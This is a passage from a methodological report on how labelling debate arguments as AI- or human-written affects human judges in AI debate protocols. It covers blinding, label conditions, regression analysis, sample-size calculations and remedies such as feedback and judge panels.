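Combining these results doesn't give an estimate for debate, because an opponent could strengthen or weaken the label's effect. An opponent who points out a false claim gives the judge better evidence than the author's identity, which should make the label matter less. But if two capable debaters contradict each other on facts the judge can't check, the judge may be left undecided, and even a weak preference could then decide the verdict.

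None of the experiments in the table had a person debate an AI in front of a judge. In such a debate, a penalty for being an AI would affect only one side. Debates between two AI systems would not be a substitute, because a penalty that affects both sides can cancel out.

Researchers could test the effect of a label directly by showing existing debate transcripts to new judges with a different label above them. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that judges do as well with finished transcripts as with live debates, at least when they can rely on checked quotations. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates and have published their data and code.

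The harder requirement is having enough judges. If Carro and colleagues had shown an AI label to half of their 92 debate judges, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 20 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, features of presentation unrelated to the truth moved verdicts by 8.6 points. A label effect of that size would matter to anyone training a model on the verdicts, but an experiment with 92 judges would probably miss it.

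## Choosing what to tell judges and testing the choice

Anyone who runs a human-judged protocol has to decide what to tell judges about the source of each argument. They can hide the source, put the same label on every argument, truthfully label human and AI arguments in a debate that contains both, or tell judges what task each debater has. Nobody seems to have compared these options with debate judges, so for now the choice has to rest on related experiments.

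### Blinding

Blinding is most useful when a person debates an AI, because a judge who can't tell which is which can't penalize the AI or defer to it. If the sides are assigned at random, blinding also hides no useful evidence, because the author's identity has no connection with which answer is true. But if debaters choose their own answers, an author's record is evidence, and blinding hides it from the judge.

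A protocol can also hide which answer the model favors. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as neutral at the start and unaware of the model's answer. In a debate between two copies of one model, hiding the model's answer probably matters more than hiding who wrote the arguments, since a judge who knows that answer can simply defer to it.

Blinding fails when judges recognize AI writing, and people vary greatly in their ability to do so. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which readers identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, about as well as guessing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people which of 60 non-fiction articles were AI-written; GPT-4o had written half. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance,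 while the five who used them often were almost always right. These five looked for formulaic sentences and words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", and they could still recognize the AI's articles after it paraphrased them.

Russell and colleagues picked four of these five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first high scorer, so the result shows only what some readers can do. The skill also doesn't always carry over to new models. One of the five recognized only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, which had just come out. But people who judge AI arguments for a living will probably become more like the frequent users. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick out the AI-written text in each pair, and those who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate. A protocol that reveals who wrote the arguments after each verdict,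 as Michael and colleagues' did, gives judges the same kind of practice. It is safer to wait until a judge has finished all the debates.

Medical researchers have a simple way to measure whether blinding worked. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, take the share of people in one group who guess a given treatment and subtract the share in the other group who guess the same one. Zero means that the guesses are unrelated to the truth. For a debate, the index is the share of AI arguments that judges attribute to an AI, minus the share of human arguments that they attribute to an AI:

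| Readers | AI authors taken for AI | Human authors taken for AI | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare users of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.05 |
| Frequent users (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 4.0% | 0.89 |
| People talking with an unidentified adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 94% | 53% | 0.41 |

The index can be near zero even when most people guess the same way. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues reanalyzed, 75% of the patients who got real acupuncture thought it was real, as did 80% of those who got a sham treatment. The index was −0.05, so blinding had worked. Similarly, blinding still works if 80% of judges think an AI wrote the human's argument, as long as 80% also think an AI wrote the AI's.

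When blinding partly fails, judges in effect apply their own labels by guessing who wrote each argument, and some guesses are wrong. Having one AI rewrite both sides in the same style might help, because both would then look like AI writing, but rewriting could also repair a weak argument or damage a good one. Live exchanges are harder to disguise than finished transcripts. Jones and colleagues delayed their LLM's replies, and it waited about as long between messages as people did. But its messages were much longer, so it still produced text almost five times as fast as people did.

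The law may also limit blinding in live protocols. Since August 2, 2026, companies that provide conversational AI systems in the European Union have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule covers genuine two-way exchanges between an AI and a person. It might therefore apply when a judge questions an AI debater, but it seems not to apply when a judge only reads a finished transcript. A lawyer would need to determine whether the rule covers a developer's internal protocol at all.

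### One label for every argument

For a debate between two AI systems, the simplest honest option is to say in the instructions that AI systems wrote both arguments. Any general trust or distrust of AI then applies to both sides and tends to cancel out. Many judges will have suspected an AI anyway, and researchers don't have to hide who wrote the arguments. The wording should be the same for both sides and shouldn't describe either system as an expert, because that word may raise trust by itself.

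A label may lead judges to take all the arguments less seriously and stay closer to their first impressions. This would show up as fewer judges changing their minds, especially among those who started with the wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer. If a label had cut that number to 10, accuracy across all 92 judges would have fallen by about 10 percentage points.

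### True labels on human and AI arguments

When people and AI systems both write arguments, a protocol can label each argument as human-written or AI-written. Labeling is honest, and it lets judges use what they know about each kind of author, such as that an AI may invent a source. If debaters choose their answers, judges can also consider each author's record.

If a coin toss assigns the answers, however, judges can't use an author's record to tell who is right. Labels can still shift verdicts, because any penalty or bonus judges attach to a label now applies to only one side. The human label may do more damage than the AI label, because readers in *Label Over Logic* were lenient toward fallacies they believed a person had written. To check for this, the team running the protocol can show the same transcripts to some judges with labels and to others without. Labels are causing a problem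 if they noticeably change how often the AI side wins, or if they lead judges to accept more false answers defended by people.

A working protocol should not falsely label an AI's argument as human, because that would mislead the people whose judgment the developers rely on. A false label may be defensible in an experiment, but it counts as deception. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* cites the American Psychological Association's rules, which allow researchers to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the participant finishes, and let participants withdraw their data.

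Debate researchers will often have trouble meeting the condition about alternatives, because they can collect real human arguments and label them truthfully. False labels also create a practical problem for teams that use the same judges repeatedly, since judges who learn that one label was false have reason to doubt later ones.

### Telling judges about the task

Researchers can also tell judges how the debate works, for example with the statement "Each debater was assigned an answer to defend, and one of the two answers is false." This gives judges a specific reason to check both sides and does not reveal who the debaters are. The statement is true only when the protocol assigns opposite answers, so a protocol that lets debaters choose their answers needs different wording.

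The best evidence for this option is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence. A generic caution seems much weaker. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically, but 89% of those in the experiment without feedback still followed an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row.

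The effect would probably be smaller in debate, where the two sides openly contradict each other. Judges might also become equally suspicious of both debaters and fall back on what they believed at the start. They would then be less confident in both their right and wrong verdicts, but no more accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a disclosure they see often, so judges who work through dozens of debates may stop noticing it.

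For debates between two AI systems with assigned answers, it seems reasonable to start by telling judges that AI systems wrote the arguments and that one answer is false. For debates between a person and an AI with assigned answers, it seems better to hide who wrote each argument but still tell judges that one answer is false. Both suggestions are judgments based on indirect evidence, so a team that depends on the verdicts should test the approach it chooses.

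### Designing the test

A direct test is to show judges the same debates under different labels. Side A appears first and side B second. The four label conditions are no labels, an AI label on both sides, an AI label on A only, and an AI label on B only. In each condition, A defends the true answer in half of the debates and B in the other half. This makes eight versions of every debate, all with the same words.

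Switching the order of speeches is easy if both debaters write each round at the same time, because neither speech in a round replies to the other. Carro and colleagues generated their debates this way, then swapped the arguments within each round to turn 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

Each judge should see only one label condition. A judge who sees some debates with labels and some without may guess the purpose of the study or conclude that people wrote the unlabeled arguments.

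When an AI wrote both arguments, the one-sided conditions raise an ethical question, because labeling only A as AI-written is accurate but encourages judges to think that a person wrote B. Oregon State University counts intentionally misleading participants as deception, so this design needs ethical review and an explanation to the judges afterward. A team with real human arguments can avoid the problem by showing half of the judges true labels on both sides and the other half no labels.

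After each debate, the team should record four things:

- **Verdict:** which answer the judge chose, along with the answer the judge favored before reading.
- **Confidence:** the probability the judge gives to the chosen answer.
- **Reading time:** how long the judge spent on the debate itself, not on the whole session.
- **Beliefs about authorship:** whether the judge thinks a person or an AI wrote each side.

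Petroff and colleagues recommend leaving "I don't know" out of questions about group membership, because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. At two hospitals in the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. People who have no idea can guess, and their guesses will balance out.

Deciding when to ask judges who wrote an argument is harder, because their guesses may depend on their verdicts. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, surveyed women in two trials of a fertility procedure that had no detectable effect on pregnancy. They randomly assigned participants to guess their treatment either early or after learning whether they were pregnant. Among the late guessers, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become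 pregnant.

Something similar happens when people judge creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which people judged which of 50 pictures a human had made, then named a favorite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, even after the analysis accounted for differences between people and between pictures. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, by contrast, people who thought they had faced an AI were more likely to have moved toward its view. It is therefore hard to predict how judges' verdicts will affect their guesses about whether an argument came from an AI.

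Asking before the verdict could make judges think about AI when they otherwise wouldn't have. A reasonable compromise is to ask most judges after the verdict but before they learn the correct answer, and to ask a small random group before the verdict. The team can leave this small group out of the main analysis. If the two groups' guesses differ, the verdicts are probably influencing the guesses made afterward.

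### Analyzing the verdicts

For the one-sided labels, the analysis needs only a short logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a choice:

logit P(choose A) = α + βX

X is +1 if only A has the AI label, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. The constant α is the advantage of appearing first. The coefficient β is the effect of the label, and it is negative if judges favor the side without the label. If β is −0.2 and the debate is otherwise even, labeling only A lowers A's share of verdicts from 50% to 45%, and labeling only B raises it to 55%.

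A negative β could reflect aversion to AI or favoritism toward the supposed human on the other side. The difference hardly matters for choosing a protocol, since either one harms the AI's side.

If the debates have real human and AI authors, the AI's argument may win because it is better. The regression then needs two terms:

logit P(choose A) = α + β₀X + β₁(X × shown)

Here X is +1 if the AI wrote A's argument and −1 if it wrote B's, and "shown" is 1 for judges who see the true labels and 0 for those who don't. β₀ measures how much the AI's text and judges' own guesses favor the AI's side, and β₁ measures how much showing the labels adds.

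When both sides are labeled, X is zero, so β can't measure the labels' effect. The team should instead compare judges' accuracy in debates where both sides are labeled with their accuracy in debates where neither is. Comparing confidence the same way, separately for right and wrong verdicts, shows whether the labels made judges less sure of all their verdicts or just the wrong ones.

A fuller regression can also show whether labels change discrimination. Let T be +1 if A defends the true answer and −1 if B does. Let S be 1 if exactly one side has a label and D be 1 if both do:

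logit P(choose A) = α + βX + γT + δ₁(T × S) + δ₂(T × D)

γ measures how strongly judges favor the true answer without labels. δ₁ and δ₂ show how much that changes with one label or two. It might seem natural to multiply T by X instead, but that product is +1 whenever the true side has the label, whether that side comes first or second. Its coefficient would push judges toward A in both cases, so it would measure something about order and not about truth.

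The running example from the model of the judge shows what different reactions would look like. Suppose the true side's argument is worth 2.0 in log-odds and the false side's 1.2, and that judges choose an answer as often as they believe it:

| Reaction to the AI label | β | δ₁ (one label) | δ₂ (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Halving the argument's weight | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
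| Closer reading, which takes 0.4 off the false argument only | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

All three reactions make β negative, so a team that looked only at β could mistake closer reading for prejudice. The two δ coefficients distinguish the three reactions. Reading time is a further check, since judges who read more closely should take longer, while judges who apply a fixed penalty don't have to. It is weak evidence by itself, because slow readers may just be confused.

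The analysis should include every judge, even those who didn't notice or believe the label, so that the groups stay comparable. The regression needs a separate baseline for each question, because some true answers are much easier to defend. It also needs one for each judge if judges see several debates. *Label Over Logic* and the study by Jones and colleagues both used models of this kind, although Jones and colleagues had to simplify some of theirs because the data couldn't support every term.

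### How many judgments the test needs

A standard formula gives the number of independent judgments needed in each group to tell two accuracy rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A team needs about 1,470 judgments per group to tell 60% accuracy from 65%, and about 350 per group to tell 60% from 70%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Even 350 judgments per group is nearly four times the number of judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment.

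One-sided labels take fewer judgments to test than shared labels because moving the label from B to A changes the verdicts by twice the label's effect. If β is −0.2, the move lowers A's share of verdicts from 55% to 45%, and detecting that takes about 400 judgments for each position of the label. A team could therefore test shared labels with about 2,940 judgments and one-sided labels with about 800 more.

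Detecting an interaction takes many more judgments than detecting an overall effect. To test whether a shared label harms judges who started out wrong more than judges who started out right, the team has to compare the label's effects in the two groups, and each estimate has its own random error. Detecting a 5-point gap between those effects takes about four times as many judgments in total as detecting a 5-point overall effect, or nearly 12,000. If the gap is only half as large as the label's overall effect, detecting it takes about 16 times as many judgments as detecting the overall effect.

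Jones and colleagues' third experiment shows how easily a study can miss an interaction. They tested whether feedback changed the value of a good track record more in conversations than for bare hints. The estimated interaction was large, at 1.09 in log-odds, or about a threefold change in the odds, but with 420 participants it was far from significant (p = 0.31).

Several judgments by one person also count for less than the same number by different people. If a judge distrusts AI, that attitude will affect all of their verdicts. When each judge stays in one label condition, the required number rises by this factor:

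1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how similar one person's judgments are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 judgments each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the team would need about 2,800 judgments per group instead of 1,470. Only about 280 people per group could supply them, so repeated judgments can save money on recruitment even though each one adds less information.

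The number of questions matters as well, because thousands of verdicts on five debates would show only how the label affects judgments of those five debates. Before collecting data, the team can simulate the experiment with plausible numbers of judges and questions, run the planned analysis on the simulated data many times, and count how often it detects the effect. Jones and colleagues chose their sample sizes by simulation based on pilot data.

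### Setting a limit and reading the result

Before collecting data, the team should set the limit for an equivalence test, which is the largest effect it can tolerate. It can choose this limit by comparing the accuracy a label might lose with the accuracy debate adds. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' main experiment. A label that lowered accuracy by 5 points would cancel nearly a third of such a gain, so 5 points is about the largest reasonable limit.

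If the label has no effect, an equivalence test with a limit of 5 percentage points either way needs about 1,640 judgments per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A limit of 3 points needs about 4,570. Teams that plan to train an AI on the verdicts may want the 3-point limit, since training can exploit small but consistent biases.

The table shows three invented results for labels on both sides, with 1,470 judgments in each group, accuracy near 60% and a limit of 5 points:

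| Change in accuracy with labels | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −4 to +2 | The effect is within the limit |
| −2.5 points | −5.5 to +0.5 | The result is inconclusive |
| −6 points | −9 to −3 | The labels reduce accuracy |

With the first result, the team can use the labels, although a loss of up to 4 points remains possible. The second result is the easiest to misread as showing that labels make no difference, because it isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss larger than the limit. The team should collect more judgments or choose another option. The third result shows harm, but the loss could be as small as 3 points, so the team can't be sure that it exceeds the limit.

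One-sided labels need their own limit for β, because average accuracy can hide their effect.

### Remedies for a detected effect

If the test shows a problem, the easiest fix is to change what judges are told. When that isn't possible or doesn't work, three other remedies have some experimental support, but none has been tested for reducing the effect of a label.

| Remedy | Most likely to help with | Support |
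|---|---|---|
| Feedback on questions with known answers | Trusting an unreliable AI | Good for changing reliance, weak for improving judgment |
| Arguments for both sides | Deference to one AI | Moderate for reducing deference, weak for overall accuracy |
| Several judges per question | Errors that differ between judges | Weak so far, and little help with a shared bias |

**Feedback on known answers** has the best evidence, since Jones and colleagues' randomized experiment showed that it changes how much people follow an AI. It is less clear that feedback makes verdicts more accurate. In their first experiment, participants were right on 51% of the final questions before the conversation and 47% after it, while in the fourth, accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. Neither experiment had a comparison group without feedback.

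When two AI systems debate by defending opposite answers, AI arguments are right exactly half the time, so knowing how often they are right doesn't help a judge choose between them. Judges would have to learn which features distinguish correct arguments from incorrect ones, and nobody has shown that a few practice rounds teach this. Practice debates might still correct a judge who starts out believing that AI arguments are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

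**Arguments for both sides** reduced deference in Recchia and colleagues' first study but didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. Participants who had read both arguments were not significantly less accurate than the model alone, whereas the other participants were, which is a further hint of a benefit. Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy also suggests a benefit, but neither study is conclusive.

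This remedy addresses only deference, because a judge who discounts everything an AI writes will discount the second argument too. It also adds nothing to a protocol that is already a debate, though it is a reason not to replace debate with a single adviser. Paying judges to try harder looks less promising. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies, and doing so made no significant difference.

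**Several judges** can outvote one judge's mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, though, majority verdicts by groups of three after debate were right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. Weighting votes by confidence added about four points, but with roughly 72 groups, even that gain could be chance. Three judges with the same individual accuracy and unrelated mistakes would reach about 67% by majority vote.

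Majority voting can magnify the effect of a shared bias. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a label lowers each judge's accuracy to 55%, the majority's accuracy falls to 57.5%, a drop of more than 7 points compared with 5 for each judge.

A panel should therefore include people whose attitudes toward AI differ, so that the label doesn't sway them all in the same direction. Carro and colleagues' study provides evidence on diversity only for AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58% to 64%, while panels of copies of one model became slightly less accurate. Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. It is not known whether human panels behave the same way, but independent votes are cheaper than discussion, which didn't improve accuracy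 when Carro and colleagues tried it with people.
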